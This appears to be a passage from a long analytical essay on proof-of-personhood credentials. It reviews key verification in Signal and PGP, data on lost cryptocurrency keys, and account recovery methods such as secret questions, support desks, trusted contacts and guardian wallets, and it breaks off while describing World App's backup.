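Ana's phone can find Ben's entry without reading the whole log. It starts in the middle, uses an index to see which half contains the entry, and repeats the step within that half. Thirty steps are enough for a billion entries, because $2^{30}$ is slightly more than a billion. Ben's phone follows the same path when it checks his entry, so both phones examine the same pages.

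Users no longer have to trust the company's server alone, but they must trust that the server and the auditors are not colluding. Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm that runs one of Signal's auditors without pay, says the app requires signatures from three auditors. Cloudflare, an internet company, and Signal itself run the other two. A malicious server could keep up two versions of the log for at most a week before phones began to show warnings. Cloudflare also audits WhatsApp's log, but sees only scrambled entries and no contact details. Users must also trust the app, since its maker writes the code that does the checking.

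The log shows that everyone sees the same key for Ben's number, but Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns that this does not show who is using the account. Someone who has taken over Ben's account passes every check. Ana also cannot use the button if she knows Ben only by a username, because the app needs his phone number.

Human attention still matters when a check fails. If a phone finds an unexpected key in its owner's entries, it displays "Automatic Key Verification is currently unavailable for your device", according to Trail of Bits. The feature can also become unavailable for mundane reasons, such as a wrong clock setting or a contact's new phone number. Someone who has learned to ignore safety number notices will probably ignore this one too. In such cases, Signal advises users to compare safety numbers by hand, which most people in the laboratory could not do.

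A personhood scheme could put the issuer's list of public keys in such a log. Each holder's phone could then automatically confirm that the holder's key is still on the list and that nobody has replaced it, and auditors could make sure that every verifier sees the same list. Invented people would be harder to catch, because Signal's log relies on the victim's phone to check for a false key. If a corrupt issuer adds ten thousand people who do not exist, no phone will detect the fraud.

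### The web of trust

PGP had no company server, so its users vouched for one another. If Carla had checked that a key belonged to Dev, she could sign it with her own key, and her signature told others that the key was genuine. GnuPG, the free version of PGP, still uses this system. It distinguishes validity, which is whether a key belongs to the person it names, from trust, which is whether that person checks other people's keys with care. The software calculates validity, but the user has to decide on trust.

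By default, GnuPG accepts a key as valid if the user has signed it personally, or if

$$f \geq 1 \quad \text{or} \quad m \geq 3,$$

where $f$ is the number of signers whom the user trusts fully and $m$ the number whom the user trusts a little. The signers' own keys must be valid too, and the chain back to the user can have at most five links. Say that Ana has checked Carla's key in person and trusts her fully. Carla's signature then makes Dev's key valid for Ana. If Ana trusts Carla only a little, she needs two more signers of the same kind. And even when Dev's key is valid, his signatures on other keys count for nothing until Ana has also rated how careful he is.

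The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on many people doing unrewarded work. Users had to meet, inspect each other's identity documents and compare fingerprints, often at "key-signing parties", and then judge how careful their acquaintances were. The signatures also showed publicly who had met whom. Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, counted about 2.7 million keys on the public servers, of which only some 45,000 belonged to the largest group in which every key could reach every other through signatures. Two strangers usually could not use the web to check each other's keys. moxie0 wrote that it "never really worked out the way everyone hoped", and one reason he gave is that the design expected people to look after a key for many years, which they did not do.

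In June 2019 an attacker attached roughly 150,000 junk signatures to the public key of Robert J. Hansen, a long-standing member of the GnuPG community, and flooded the key of the developer Daniel Kahn Gillmor as well. Loading these keys could slow GnuPG until it was unusable. The key servers accepted signatures from anyone, copied them to one another and never deleted anything, so that no government could force an operator to remove or replace a key. The operators could not remove the junk signatures without giving up this design. Within weeks, GnuPG's developers changed the program to ignore other people's signatures when it fetches keys from a server, which cut the web of trust off from its main directory.

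### Vouching for people

Some personhood schemes, such as Proof of Humanity, ask members to vouch for newcomers. PGP's history suggests that these schemes will stay small if vouching is an unpaid chore, and that they need strict limits on who can vouch for whom. Members should have to give something up to vouch for a newcomer, get the newcomer's consent, and be able to withdraw the vouch later. PGP users could withdraw a signature, but anyone could add one to a key on the servers without giving anything up or getting the owner's consent.

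Proof of personhood also requires uniqueness, which PGP does not. A PGP signature certifies that a key belongs to Dev, and it does no harm if he has a second key with equally good signatures, but a personhood credential has to be his only one. Carla can't check this on her own, however attentive she is, because she can recognise her old friend Dev without knowing that he enrolled last year with the help of other friends. The scheme has to compare him with all its other members, or make everyone enrol at the same moment.

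Members who vouch can also be inattentive, and an impostor can choose whom to ask. Suppose each member would wrongly vouch for a skilled impostor 5% of the time, independently of the others. An impostor who can ask 50 members gets at least one vouch with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. If the scheme requires three vouches, the chance is still 46%, and it rises to 88% if the impostor can ask 100 members. If the scheme instead picks three members at random, allows one attempt and requires all three to agree, the chance falls to $0.05^3$, or about one in 8,000. In this model, limiting whom the applicant can ask helps more than requiring an extra vouch. One in 8,000 is optimistic because real members' mistakes are not independent, and a convincing fake may fool all three. Random selection also means that the vouchers are strangers who can't draw on years of acquaintance.

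Errors also spread from one vouch to the next. In Häring and colleagues' pilot study, two of nine participants verified one journalist, asked that journalist for another's safety number, and then accepted people they had earlier found suspicious. The first journalist was also an impostor, so the answer added no evidence. An impostor who joins a vouching scheme can likewise vouch for others, unless new members have to wait before vouching or the scheme removes everyone an exposed impostor has let in.

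In-person vouching has better prospects because it relies on something people already do well. The untrained pairs in the 2017 study turned to faces, voices and shared memories without being asked. This was the wrong way to find Mallory, but it is a suitable way to tell whether a living person is present. Software can now imitate a face and a voice on a video call, so the meeting has to be physical. At the pseudonym parties of Ford and Strauss, guests did not need to know each other, and everyone could watch the organisers stamp each hand. Holding all the parties on the same day also served as the uniqueness check.

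Paying the vouchers would address a different weakness, the lack of any reason to be careful. Staff who check people all day can learn what to look for, and Vaziripour and colleagues' slides show that even a few minutes of instruction can help a lot. An employer can also send in fake applicants at random and count how many get through. That would solve the problem of the 33 harmless notices, because staff would know that some applicants were fake, whereas a Signal user may never face a real attack.

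No study in this literature has compared paid and unpaid vouching, and there is reason to doubt that payment makes people more careful. Participants in Häring and colleagues' study had money at stake, and 7 of 18 still sent the files. Paying staff for each successful enrolment would reward them for approving people without proper checks, so a scheme should pay by the hour and charge staff for mistakes. Paid staff can also take bribes, and a clerk who deliberately enrols invented people will do more damage than a careless friend.

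## Keeping a key for years: what lost crypto wallets show

People can check a key in a few minutes, but they must keep it for as long as the credential lasts. The laboratory studies of email and messaging apps were too short to show how people manage this. Cryptocurrency provides a longer record, because millions of people have held private keys since 2009 with their own money at stake, often with nobody to help after a mistake.

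A bitcoin is an entry in a public ledger. To spend it, the owner needs a signature from the right private key, which is the network's only test of ownership. Some people hold the key themselves, which is called self-custody. They usually keep it in a wallet, an app or small device that stores keys and signs payments. Others leave their coins with a custodian, typically an exchange such as Coinbase or Binance, which holds the keys and gives each customer a login. A customer who forgets the password can reset it, but someone in self-custody who loses the key and has no backup loses the coins for good.

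### How twelve words hold a key

A Bitcoin private key is a number of up to 78 digits, which is hard to copy without mistakes. Most wallets instead show the owner a seed phrase, a list of 12 or 24 ordinary words from which the software can rebuild every key in the wallet.

To make a 12-word phrase, the wallet first draws 128 random bits, the equivalent of 128 coin tosses. It runs them through SHA-256, a relative of the function behind Signal's safety numbers, and adds the first four bits of the result as a checksum. Then it cuts the string into twelve groups of 11 bits:

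$$128 + 4 = 132 = 12 \times 11$$

Eleven bits can take $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ values, and the standard list has exactly 2,048 words, so each group picks out one word.

The checksum catches most copying errors. If the owner writes down a wrong word that is also on the list, the wallet will reject the phrase about 15 times out of 16. The checksum also helps recover missing words. When one word is illegible, only about 128 of the 2,048 candidates fit, and software can try them all in moments. Two missing words leave about 262,000 possibilities, which software can still search easily. Six missing words leave $2^{62}$, or more than four billion billion, so someone who hides the phrase in two halves and loses one cannot in practice recover it.

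Guessing a whole phrase is hopeless as long as the bits are truly random. In the summer of 2026, thieves exploited a flaw in Coldcard, a device for keeping Bitcoin keys offline. The flaw had caused it to generate phrases with too little randomness. Muncaster (2026) put the losses at $89 million on 3 August in *Coldcard Users Lose $89m After Bitcoin Wallet Is Hacked*, and a week later Roberts (2026) put them at $100 million or more in *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most*. The victims were security-conscious people who had followed the usual advice. Backing up a key carefully does not help if the key was weak from the start, and ordinary users cannot detect this weakness.

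A seed phrase works in any compatible wallet, without the owner's phone, PIN or fingerprint. Some wallets let the owner add a passphrase as a further secret. In the forum post *Towards New Self-Custody Best Practices*, Seed Cat (2026), a developer of tools for recovering seed phrases, advises new users against passphrases because forgetting them is the most common trap.

Designers of digital identity wallets have borrowed the seed phrase from crypto wallets. In *SoK: Self-Sovereign Digital Identities*, Ambati, Myers and colleagues (2026) reviewed systems in which people hold their own identity documents and found that these systems typically derive all of a user's keys from one seed phrase. Anyone who obtains the phrase then controls the identity. The paper describes recovering lost keys as "arguably the most critical unsolved problem".

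### How many people lose a key

Krombholz and colleagues (2016), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, surveyed 990 Bitcoin users and found that 22% had lost money through security breaches or their own errors. In an older survey reported by Silicon Republic, which separated some of the causes, nearly one-sixth of respondents had lost bitcoin by losing their keys, and more than a quarter had lost it because an exchange went out of business or was hacked.

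Neither survey gives a yearly rate, but the first can be used to estimate a rough minimum. Krombholz and colleagues finished collecting answers by 2015, when Bitcoin was six years old, so nobody in the sample could have held coins for much longer than that. If the risk was the same every year, it was at least 4%, because $1 - 0.96^6$ is about 22%. This estimate includes theft, and people with a loss to report may be more likely to answer a survey about security. Bitcoin was also almost worthless at first, so many early users had little reason to look after their keys.

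Abramova, Voskobojnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Bits Under the Mattress*, surveyed 395 cryptocurrency owners in early 2020. They recruited about half through forums, Twitter and cryptocurrency companies, and the rest through a commercial panel. They used a statistical analysis of attitudes to risk to divide the owners into experienced enthusiasts ("cypherpunks"), people who doubted their ability to protect a key ("rookies"), and investors and traders who were confident but worried about security ("hodlers"). Almost 40% of the hodlers and 18% of the rookies had had a key stolen, but most cypherpunks had not. Skill probably explains part of the difference, but hodlers were also more attractive targets, since a quarter of them held more than $100,000, compared with about one in seven of the others.

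People with more to lose took more care. In all three groups, owners with more than $10,000 were more likely to choose a hardware wallet, a separate device that keeps the keys offline. Among rookies, the estimated probability of choosing one rose from 21% to 33%. A personhood credential has no balance showing what it is worth, so holders may well protect it only as carefully as they would a small sum.

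Beginners also lose keys because they do not understand what they have. Abramova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Voskobojnikov and others interviewed ten users and ten non-users. Newcomers often did not know where their keys were, and some recalled deleting them by accident, a mistake that was also easy to make in PGP 5.0 twenty years earlier.

The most recent figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. In *Lost or Locked Out*, the crypto company Oobit reports that forgotten passwords caused 33% of the cases where respondents lost access, and lost second factors, such as login codes from a phone app, caused 20%. According to Agility PR, which summarises what appears to be the same survey, lost seed phrases caused another 21%. Of those who lost access, 31% never recovered their money, and 30% had not realised that the loss could be permanent. Only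 15% of respondents had ever tested their recovery method.

The crypto exchange Kraken's survey, *Nearly half of crypto holders see themselves as their greatest security threat*, found that 67% of respondents had made at least one common error, such as misplacing a key or sending coins to the wrong wallet. Some of those errors may not have lost anyone money, and Kraken, as a custodian, benefits when people distrust themselves. Even so, its finding that 48% feared their own mistakes more than theft or fraud is plausible.

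### Where people put the words

The wallet shows the recovery words once and asks the owner to write them down. Researchers mostly cannot see what happens next. CoinCover's *Self-Backup in the Wild* reports hour-long interviews from December 2025 with eight wallet users, four in the UK and four in the US. CoinCover sells recovery services, and eight interviews are too few to show how common any habit is, but they give a good idea of the habits themselves.

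Most participants had written the phrase on paper and hidden it in one or more places that only they knew, such as under a mattress, in a drawer or among personal documents. One had copied parts of the phrase and hidden each part somewhere different in the house. Another had spread copies among a home safe, a parent's house, a friend's or cousin's house and some tax papers. One kept phrases in unencrypted notes on a computer and, knowing this was unsafe, mixed in decoys, so the owner had to remember which phrases were real. One participant described a colleague who wiped his hardware wallets every weekend and started again with new phrases, risking a mistake each time.

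A copy of a key that is hidden well enough to escape a burglar may also be impossible for the owner or the owner's heirs to find. But a copy that the owner can easily find again is also easy for others to find. Digital copies add the risk that a thief can collect thousands at once. Bitcoin Magazine connects a string of emptied wallets to the 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass.

One of the eight had kept no seed phrases for early wallets, repeatedly lost access to them, and started another wallet each time. This was tolerable while the sums were small, but proof of personhood rules out starting over, even for people with almost nothing at stake.

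Backups also fail because people don't test them. Seed Cat advises owners to stamp the words into a steel plate, then wipe the device and restore it from the plate before storing much money on it. Another forum member, Anzus, adds that many users create a backup but never check that it contains everything they need. Restoring from the backup is the most useful step, but it is also the one a nervous beginner is least likely to take, because it means erasing a working wallet.

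### Coins that do not move

Estimates of permanently lost bitcoin rely on the ledger, which shows when each coin last moved. Analysts assume that some share of the coins that have not moved for a long time belong to people who have lost their keys. Crypto Valley Journal treats five years without movement as a sign that the key is probably gone.

Fortune (2017) published a low estimate of 2,767,468 lost bitcoins and a high estimate of nearly 4 million, the figure that Abramova and colleagues quote. These are about 13% and 19% of the 21 million bitcoins that can ever exist. The low estimate assumes that 30% of the coins belonging to long-term holders are lost. It is less precise than its seven digits suggest, because nobody can check that share, and moving it up or down changes the total by hundreds of thousands of coins.

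Both estimates also count as lost all the coins held by Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor. Crypto Valley Journal puts that holding at more than 980,000 coins, which would be over a third of the low estimate. The ledger would look the same whether Satoshi had died, destroyed the keys or decided not to sell.

Some losses are certain because the owners have described them. James Howells, a Welshman, threw away a hard drive with the key to 7,500 bitcoins, and The Next Web reported that he was seeking permission to search the landfill. Stefan Thomas still has the drive that holds his keys but has forgotten its password. Most dormant coins come with no such account, and a patient investor's coins look the same as those of someone who threw out a laptop. An heir may also still find a key written on paper in a drawer. Estimating losses from dormancy also misses recent ones, because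 a coin whose key was lost last month still looks active.

For anyone planning a personhood scheme, the larger problem is that these estimates count coins rather than people. Howells's mistake counts as much as 7,500 people losing one bitcoin each, so the total doesn't show how often people lose their keys. An issuer has even less information than an analyst with the Bitcoin ledger, because it does not see credentials in use and can't tell a lost one from one its holder never needed.

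### Five places for a key

In *A first look at the usability of bitcoin key management*, Eskandari and colleagues (2018) compared the available ways to manage keys by ease of use and resistance to loss and theft. They found many of the tasks full of confusing abstractions. The table similarly compares the places to store a key that matter to proof of personhood.

| Where the key is | What loses it | Who else could use it |
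|---|---|---|
| Paper, as a seed phrase | Fire, water, a house move, a forgotten hiding place | Anyone who reads or photographs it |
| One secure chip, with no copy | Loss, theft or breakage of the device, a forgotten PIN | Someone who has both the device and the PIN |
| Synced cloud keychain | Losing the cloud account through a forgotten password, a lost second factor or a suspension | Someone who takes over the account or unlocks one of its devices |
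| Custodian | Bankruptcy, fraud, a hack or a closed account | The custodian, its staff, and anyone who breaks into it or into the customer's login |
| Split among three parties, any two of which suffice | Loss of two shares before the owner replaces the first | Any two parties acting together, or a thief who gets two shares |

Most hardware wallets come with a seed phrase, so they have the weaknesses of paper, even though they seem to belong in the second row. A thief who finds the steel plate with the phrase on it does not need the device. A login key that never leaves a phone's chip avoids this risk but is lost if the phone is lost.

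Splitting a key does best on paper. Suppose that each share has a 3% chance of disappearing in a year, independently of the others, and that the owner replaces any missing share at the end of the year. The chance of losing at least two of the three is

$$3 \times 0.03^2 \times 0.97 + 0.03^3 \approx 0.26\%,$$

compared with 3% for a single key. A thief must also get hold of two shares. But the calculation assumes that the owner notices a missing share, and people rarely check things they do not use. In Bitcoin, splitting also brings extra chores. Seed Cat explains that the usual arrangement for beginners involves three devices, three seed phrases and a copy of all three public keys, and that an owner who fails to back up the public keys can lose the money. Seed Cat therefore prefers two devices from different makers, both of which must sign, with backups of each kept in separate places. Anzus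 objects that this still means more backup material and more ways for an inexperienced user to go wrong.

Encrypting a backup gives the user another key to keep. *SoK: Cryptographic Key Recovery* (2026), a review of methods for regaining access to cryptocurrency, describes a design that stores a seed phrase in parts and requires the user to keep the decryption keys for all of them. The design's developers measured its speed but did no user study.

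### The owner or a custodian

Supporters of self-custody point to the exchanges that failed. A custodian can lose all its customers' keys in a day, whereas people who hold their own keys lose them one at a time. *I just have faith in my wallet to not mismanage my crypto* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists losses of about $480 million at Mt. Gox in 2014, $8.9 billion at FTX in 2022 and $1.5 billion at Bybit in 2025. FTX had more than five million users, and customers' money had gone to a trading firm that its founder also controlled.

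The argument is even stronger for personhood. Owners will eventually notice if a dishonest custodian steals their coins, but customers would see nothing missing if a custodian of personhood keys impersonated them at sites they had never visited.

Most people manage keys badly, and many of them know it. Abramova and colleagues found that nearly half of the rookies they surveyed either shared control of their keys with a trusted person or left them with a service such as an exchange. They recommend custodians for this group, and self-custody for people who have the skill and want the responsibility. For beginners with small sums, they also suggest a middle option, in which the phone encrypts the key and saves it to a cloud service.

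People can only choose sensibly between custodial and self-custodial wallets if they know which kind they have. Liu and colleagues interviewed 22 users and surveyed another 430, and only 35.3% of the survey participants understood that a centralised exchange holds the private keys. About 17% preferred to trust wallets under their own control but were using custodians. After FTX collapsed, people trusted custodians less. Yet most users of exchanges that did not file financial reports with the US regulator left their money where it was, and those who did withdraw it often moved everything to an ordinary bank instead of a wallet of their own. They seem to have wanted a better custodian, which is reasonable for savings, since banks protect them with insurance and help desks.

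A personhood scheme can give people some of the help a custodian gives without holding their keys. Nobody can replace lost bitcoins, but a person who loses a credential still has the same body and usually the same documents, which an issuer can in principle check again. Someone with a personhood key therefore needs a custodian less than someone with bitcoins does, provided that the scheme can replace a credential without letting one person hold two.

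### Three per cent a year

The rates in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose that 3% of holders lose their key each year, a little under the minimum of 4% from the 2016 survey, which included thefts. Over ten years, the share who lose a key at least once is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%.$$

In a scheme with 18 million users, about the size of World ID in spring 2026, a 3% annual loss rate means 540,000 lost keys a year, or nearly 1,500 a day. If every user has a separate backup that fails 5% of the time, only 27,000 a year are locked out.

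The second figure holds only if the backup fails independently of the phone, and a backup in the phone's own cloud account does not. Logging in to that account often requires a second factor from the phone. The phone also fills in the account password automatically, so the owner may not have typed it for years. A thief who has watched the owner enter their PIN may be able to change the password before the owner gets home. The lost second factors in Oobit's survey show that such lockouts happen, but not how often they involve a missing phone.

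A small overlap matters a great deal. Let $c$ be the share of losses in which the phone and the backup go together. The number of people locked out each year is then

$$540{,}000 \times \bigl(c + (1 - c) \times 0.05\bigr).$$

With $c$ at 10%, the total is about 78,000, almost three times the estimate for independent failures, and with $c$ at 30% it is about 181,000. The 5% assumption may also be optimistic. If backups failed 31% of the time, the rate at which Oobit's respondents failed to recover their money, about 167,000 people would be locked out even with no overlap.

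None of these surveys followed the same people from year to year, so they can't show how often people lose a phone, the account behind it, or both at once, which are the rates a designer most needs. Mangipudi, Chatzigiannis and colleagues (2025) note in *Web3 Recovery Mechanisms and User Preferences* that it is unclear even how many people use the various wallet recovery methods. An issuer could collect some of this evidence by asking everyone the uniqueness check rejects what happened, and publishing the totals. That would give a first estimate, although some answers would come from people trying to cheat and it would miss those who never come back.

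Until then, adding a second backup of a different kind helps more than making the first more reliable. In the case with a 10% overlap, 78,000 people a year lose both the phone and the cloud copy. If each of them also had a spare device at home that failed one time in five, for reasons unrelated to the other two losses, fewer than 16,000 would be locked out.

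## Regaining access after a loss

Some people will lose every backup, however many a scheme offers. In a scheme the size of World ID, that means thousands of people a year. Each must prove to a company, a friend or a piece of software that they own a key they no longer have, and impostors will make the same claim. Accepting weaker evidence, whether a code, an answer to a question or a voice, lets in more owners but also more impostors. Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Web Authentication and Recovery*, call this trade-off unavoidable.

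The impostor can also pick the easiest way in. If a fingerprint and a secure chip protect Ana's credential but an emailed link can reset it, a thief needs only access to her email. Ana will have to attempt recovery without the phone she usually relies on to remember things, perhaps years after she set recovery up.

*SoK: Cryptographic Key Recovery* reviews 77 systems and distinguishes two kinds of recovery. Some systems give the owner the old key back, so the credential works as before, but any copy a thief has made works too. Others replace the old key with a new one, which shuts the thief out. Somebody has to approve the change, and a personhood issuer must also make sure that the person doesn't end up with two credentials. Only three of the 77 systems came with a user study, so the best evidence on how people cope with recovery comes from ordinary online accounts.

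### Secret questions

For years, websites let people back into their accounts if they could name their first pet or their mother's birthplace. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) examined this practice at Google in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, using hundreds of millions of questions and answers. Questions that were easy for users were also easy for attackers. An attacker who guessed "pizza" had a 19.7% chance of naming an English speaker's favourite food on the first try, according to *New Research*, a summary on Google's security blog (Bursztein and Caron, 2015). Harder questions were difficult for users too, and only 22% could recall their library card number and 9% their frequent flyer number. Among English-speaking users in the US, 40% could not give their answer when they needed it.

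People forget their answers to secret questions over time. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* reports that users remembered their "favourite food" answer 74% of the time after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year. Some users had given false answers to make guessing harder, but many of them chose the same false answers, which made guessing easier.

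Asking two questions does not help much. The two that people remembered best were their city of birth (79%) and their father's middle name (74%). With ten guesses, an attacker had a 6.9% chance on the first and 14.6% on the second. For both together, the owner's chance and the attacker's chance are

$$0.79 \times 0.74 \approx 58\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.069 \times 0.146 \approx 1\%.$$

Bursztein and Caron report that users recall the answer to the easiest secret question slightly more than 79% of the time, but recall the answers to two questions together only 59% of the time. They put an attacker's chance of guessing both answers within ten tries at 1%. An attacker who knows the family has a better chance, since anyone who knows one answer probably knows the other. A personhood issuer has a further reason to avoid secret questions, because it would have to collect personal facts about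 people whose names it has promised not to need.

### Asking the support desk

Losing the second factor for a website login is much like losing a personhood key, because the user has lost something on their phone that only the service can replace. In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) opened accounts on 71 websites, switched on the second factor and waited a week. They then tried to get back in without it, while still able to read their email. If a site had no automatic way to do this, they wrote to it saying they had lost a backpack with their phone and wallet.

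The researchers regained 37 of the 71 accounts and lost 30, and four sites had not answered when they submitted the paper. For 26 of the 37, access to the email account was enough. Four sites let them in at the first request without questions. Others asked for details such as the date the account was created or the name of the internet provider, which a thief could often find in the inbox. Two business services asked the account's owner for permission to let the locked-out user back in. The researchers were the only user, so they received the request and approved it.

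The same support desks turned away a genuine owner almost half the time. Thirteen sites asked for identity documents or similar papers, which the researchers declined to send. The researchers could not reach six, in some cases because free accounts came without support. The accounts held little, which led some staff to conclude that they could safely return them to the person asking and others to conclude that losing them would do no harm.

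The accounts were new, free and nearly empty, and the sample left out banks, which may be stricter. The researchers were the real owners, so the study did not measure how often a thief would succeed. It does show that for those 26 accounts, the second factor gave little protection against anyone who had broken into the owner's email account, where most sites also send password resets.

Websites did little to prepare users for losing their second factor. Of the 39 sites that gave out backup codes, six tried to check that the user had kept them. Amft and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 sites and found that about a quarter gave no public guidance on what to do after such a loss.

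### Codes, PINs and encrypted backups

Support staff cannot help when only the user's devices hold the keys, as in services with end-to-end encryption. Blessing and colleagues examined 22 of the most widely used of these services, for storage, email, messaging and passwords. Seventeen offer or require a recovery code, a random string usually 24 to 64 characters long that the user must keep safe.

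Signal chose this method when it added backups in September 2025. The phone makes a 64-character recovery key that never reaches Signal's servers (jimio, 2025, *Introducing Signal Secure Backups*). Users have to switch the feature on, and if they lose the key they lose the backup for good. Before Signal added backups, anyone who broke their phone lost their message history, so the feature is an improvement even though some people will lose their keys.

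Höltervennhoff and others surveyed 281 users of the encrypted email service Tutanota about their recovery codes, in a study that Blessing and colleagues summarise. About 12% believed the company could help if they lost the code, and only 14.8% had saved it in more than one place. These people had sought out a privacy service, so the general public would probably do worse. Blessing and colleagues also describe an easy mistake, in which a user takes a screenshot of the code and the phone uploads it to the cloud account that the code unlocks.

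A short PIN is easier to keep. Facebook Messenger lets users protect their message backup with a four-digit PIN, and special hardware allows only ten attempts to enter it. A thief guessing at random would succeed one time in a thousand, but people often choose birthdays, so a thief who knows the owner has better odds. Without the hardware's limit, a computer could try all 10,000 PINs in hours at most. Signal, which uses a PIN for other account data, spreads the secret over hardware from several makers so that a flaw in one maker's hardware would not expose it. In one study, 12% of Signal users said they still forgot their PIN at least occasionally, and in a survey about a quarter said they rarely or never confirmed it when the app reminded them.

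Apple has offered end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data since late 2022. It leaves the feature off by default, citing the risk of permanent loss, and lets users name a trusted contact who can help them regain access. Apple withdrew the feature in the UK in 2025 after the government ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. A provider that can let a locked-out customer back in can also receive such an order, so a personhood scheme should expect governments to take an interest in whoever runs its recovery.

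One way to limit that power is to split it. The email provider StartMail can restore a customer's key, but only if two employees use their own keys together. Messenger can store a copy of the recovery code in the user's Google Drive or iCloud, so a thief has to break into accounts at two companies, and the user is locked out only after losing both. Blessing and colleagues recommend this approach because users don't have to memorize a code or keep a record of it.

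### Friends as witnesses

Friends can recognise a person who has lost every device and forgotten every code. *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know* (Schechter, Egelman and Reeder, 2009) tested this idea with users of Microsoft's Hotmail. Each user had named four "trustees" months earlier. To get back into the account, the user had to phone or visit them and collect three codes. Each trustee who recognised the user could fetch a code from a Microsoft website and pass it on.

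Of the 19 participants who reached at least one trustee, 17 succeeded. Eight had all three codes within 100 minutes, and 15 had them within two days. This success rate is overstated because 30 people had opened the instructions, and 11 of them never spoke to a trustee. Some were too busy and would probably have tried harder with a real account at stake. One participant had entered wrong email addresses for all four trustees. Another texted her trustees, and two of them refused to help because they had read on the website that texts are easy to fake.

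Thirteen of the 18 people who obtained at least two codes had to ask the system who their trustees were, though they had chosen them no more than six months earlier. A system that shows the owner who the trustees are may also show a thief whom to approach.

Schechter and colleagues then attacked the system. With help from a well-known hacker, they wrote an email asking trustees for a code and had 15 participants send it from new accounts in their own names, just as an impostor would. Of 89 trustees, four gave away a code or the means to get one, 33 did not respond, and the other 52 contacted the real owner. An attacker needs three codes before anyone raises the alarm. With four trustees, this can happen only if the first three all send a code, or if exactly one of them ignores the email, so the chance is

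$$P_c^3\,(1 + 3P_d) = 0.045^3 \times (1 + 3 \times 0.37) \approx 0.02\%,$$

where $P_c$ is the share of trustees who send a code and $P_d$ the share who ignore the request. If two codes were enough, it would still be under half a per cent.

Phone calls from people close to the owner worked far better. Nine pairs, nearly all spouses or old friends, called each other's trustees and tried to talk them into giving up a code. They succeeded in 19 of 42 calls, or 45%. At that rate, and if nobody raised the alarm, a caller who reached all four trustees would collect at least three codes 24% of the time and at least two 61% of the time. These callers were about as well placed as an attacker can be, and the trustees had not known they had been chosen. Schechter and colleagues suggest asking trustees for their consent first, which would also have caught the four wrong addresses.

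Facebook introduced a similar feature, Trusted Contacts, in 2013. A user chose three to five friends, who could send codes to unlock the account. In 2022 the company told users it was ending the feature and gave no reason, according to WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2022). KOB's *Facebook password security* describes how this affected a reporter's mother, who had changed her phone number and lost the Hotmail address she had signed up with. Facebook would send its code only to a phone number, email address or WhatsApp number on file. Scammers had also exploited the feature. Blessing and colleagues cite a 2017 alert by the digital rights group Access Now about phishing messages that told people they were somebody's trusted contact.

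Recovery through friends has since come back. Google's *Recovery Contacts* describes a version in which the locked-out user gives a code to a chosen friend, who confirms it in response to a message from Google. Because the code goes from the user to the friend, a thief gains nothing by asking the friend to read one out, but can still phone the friend, pretend to be the user and dictate a code. When Blessing and colleagues looked, none of the 300 most visited websites offered recovery through friends, but five of the 22 encrypted services they studied did.

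### How many guardians, and how many approvals

Cryptocurrency developers have built this idea into software and call the chosen friends guardians. In a social-recovery wallet, the account is a small program on a public ledger, and it accepts a new key if enough guardians sign a request. In the Ethereum Foundation's example, a holder who loses a phone has five guardians, any three of whom can approve a new key. The program then waits 48 hours, though the delay in wallets in use ranges from 36 hours to 14 days. If nobody cancels the request with the old key during that time, the new key replaces the old one.

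The number of approvals decides how the risk is shared between lockout and theft. If each of five guardians responds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three approvals is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

With $p = 0.8$ this comes to 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, or 94%. If $p$ is instead the probability that a given guardian would help a thief, the same formula gives the chance that at least three would.

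| Approvals needed, out of five | Owner succeeds if each guardian responds 80% of the time | Owner succeeds if each responds 50% of the time | Enough guardians are corrupt, at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 99% | 81% | 2.3% |
| Three | 94% | 50% | 0.12% |
| Four | 74% | 19% | 0.003% |

Requiring three guardian approvals instead of two makes collusion about twenty times less likely. It only slightly lowers the owner's chance of regaining access if the guardians are responsive, but lowers it a great deal if they are not. No number of approvals makes up for unresponsive guardians, so the owner does better to choose people who respond reliably.

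These figures assume that the guardians act independently, but people tend to choose guardians who know each other. Suppose three of the five live in one household and always act together. The household can approve a request on its own, and the other two guardians cannot. The chance of collusion therefore rises from 0.12% to 5%, the chance that the household is corrupt, and the owner's chance of recovery falls from 94% to 80%. Even a 1% chance that a single event, such as a family quarrel or a scam that spreads through a group chat, turns all five against the owner raises the risk of collusion to about 1.1%, nearly ten times the figure for independent guardians.

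Neglected lists do similar damage. If two of the five guardians have died, moved on or lost their own keys, the other three must all respond, which happens $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the time. If guardians lose their keys at the 3% a year used earlier for holders and nobody replaces them, the owner's chance of recovery falls to about two in three after ten years. Old friends may also have become strangers or enemies. If the chance that each guardian would help a thief has risen from 5% to 15%, there is a 2.7% chance that at least three of the five would. The Ethereum Foundation notes that nothing on the ledger shows when a list has gone stale, so the owner gets no warning. But the ledger can reveal the guardians to everyone, unless the wallet hides them with a zero-knowledge proof.

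The waiting period protects only an owner who still has the old key and notices the request. Somebody who opens the app once a month and gets no other alert has about a 7% chance of opening it during a 48-hour wait and 47% during a 14-day wait. Because people use a personhood credential so rarely, a scheme would need the longer wait or a good way to send alerts. But a genuine owner who has lost the key cannot prove personhood anywhere during those two weeks.

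### World App's backup

World App, the phone app of Tools for Humanity, combines several of these ideas. Tools for Humanity's *Introduction to Backup*, in its August 2026 form, describes a system built around a root key, a 256-bit secret on the phone from which the app derives its other keys. The backup has to bring this key to a new phone without letting any one company read it. Setting it up takes four steps, all of which the app performs:

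1. It gathers the root key, the files that accompany the World ID credential and the user's other credentials into one bundle.
2. It creates a fresh key pair and encrypts the bundle with the public half. The result is the sealed backup.
3. It encrypts the private half once for each "main factor", which is a way for the user to log in later. This can be a passkey, a key in Apple's iCloud Keychain, or an account with an outside login provider.
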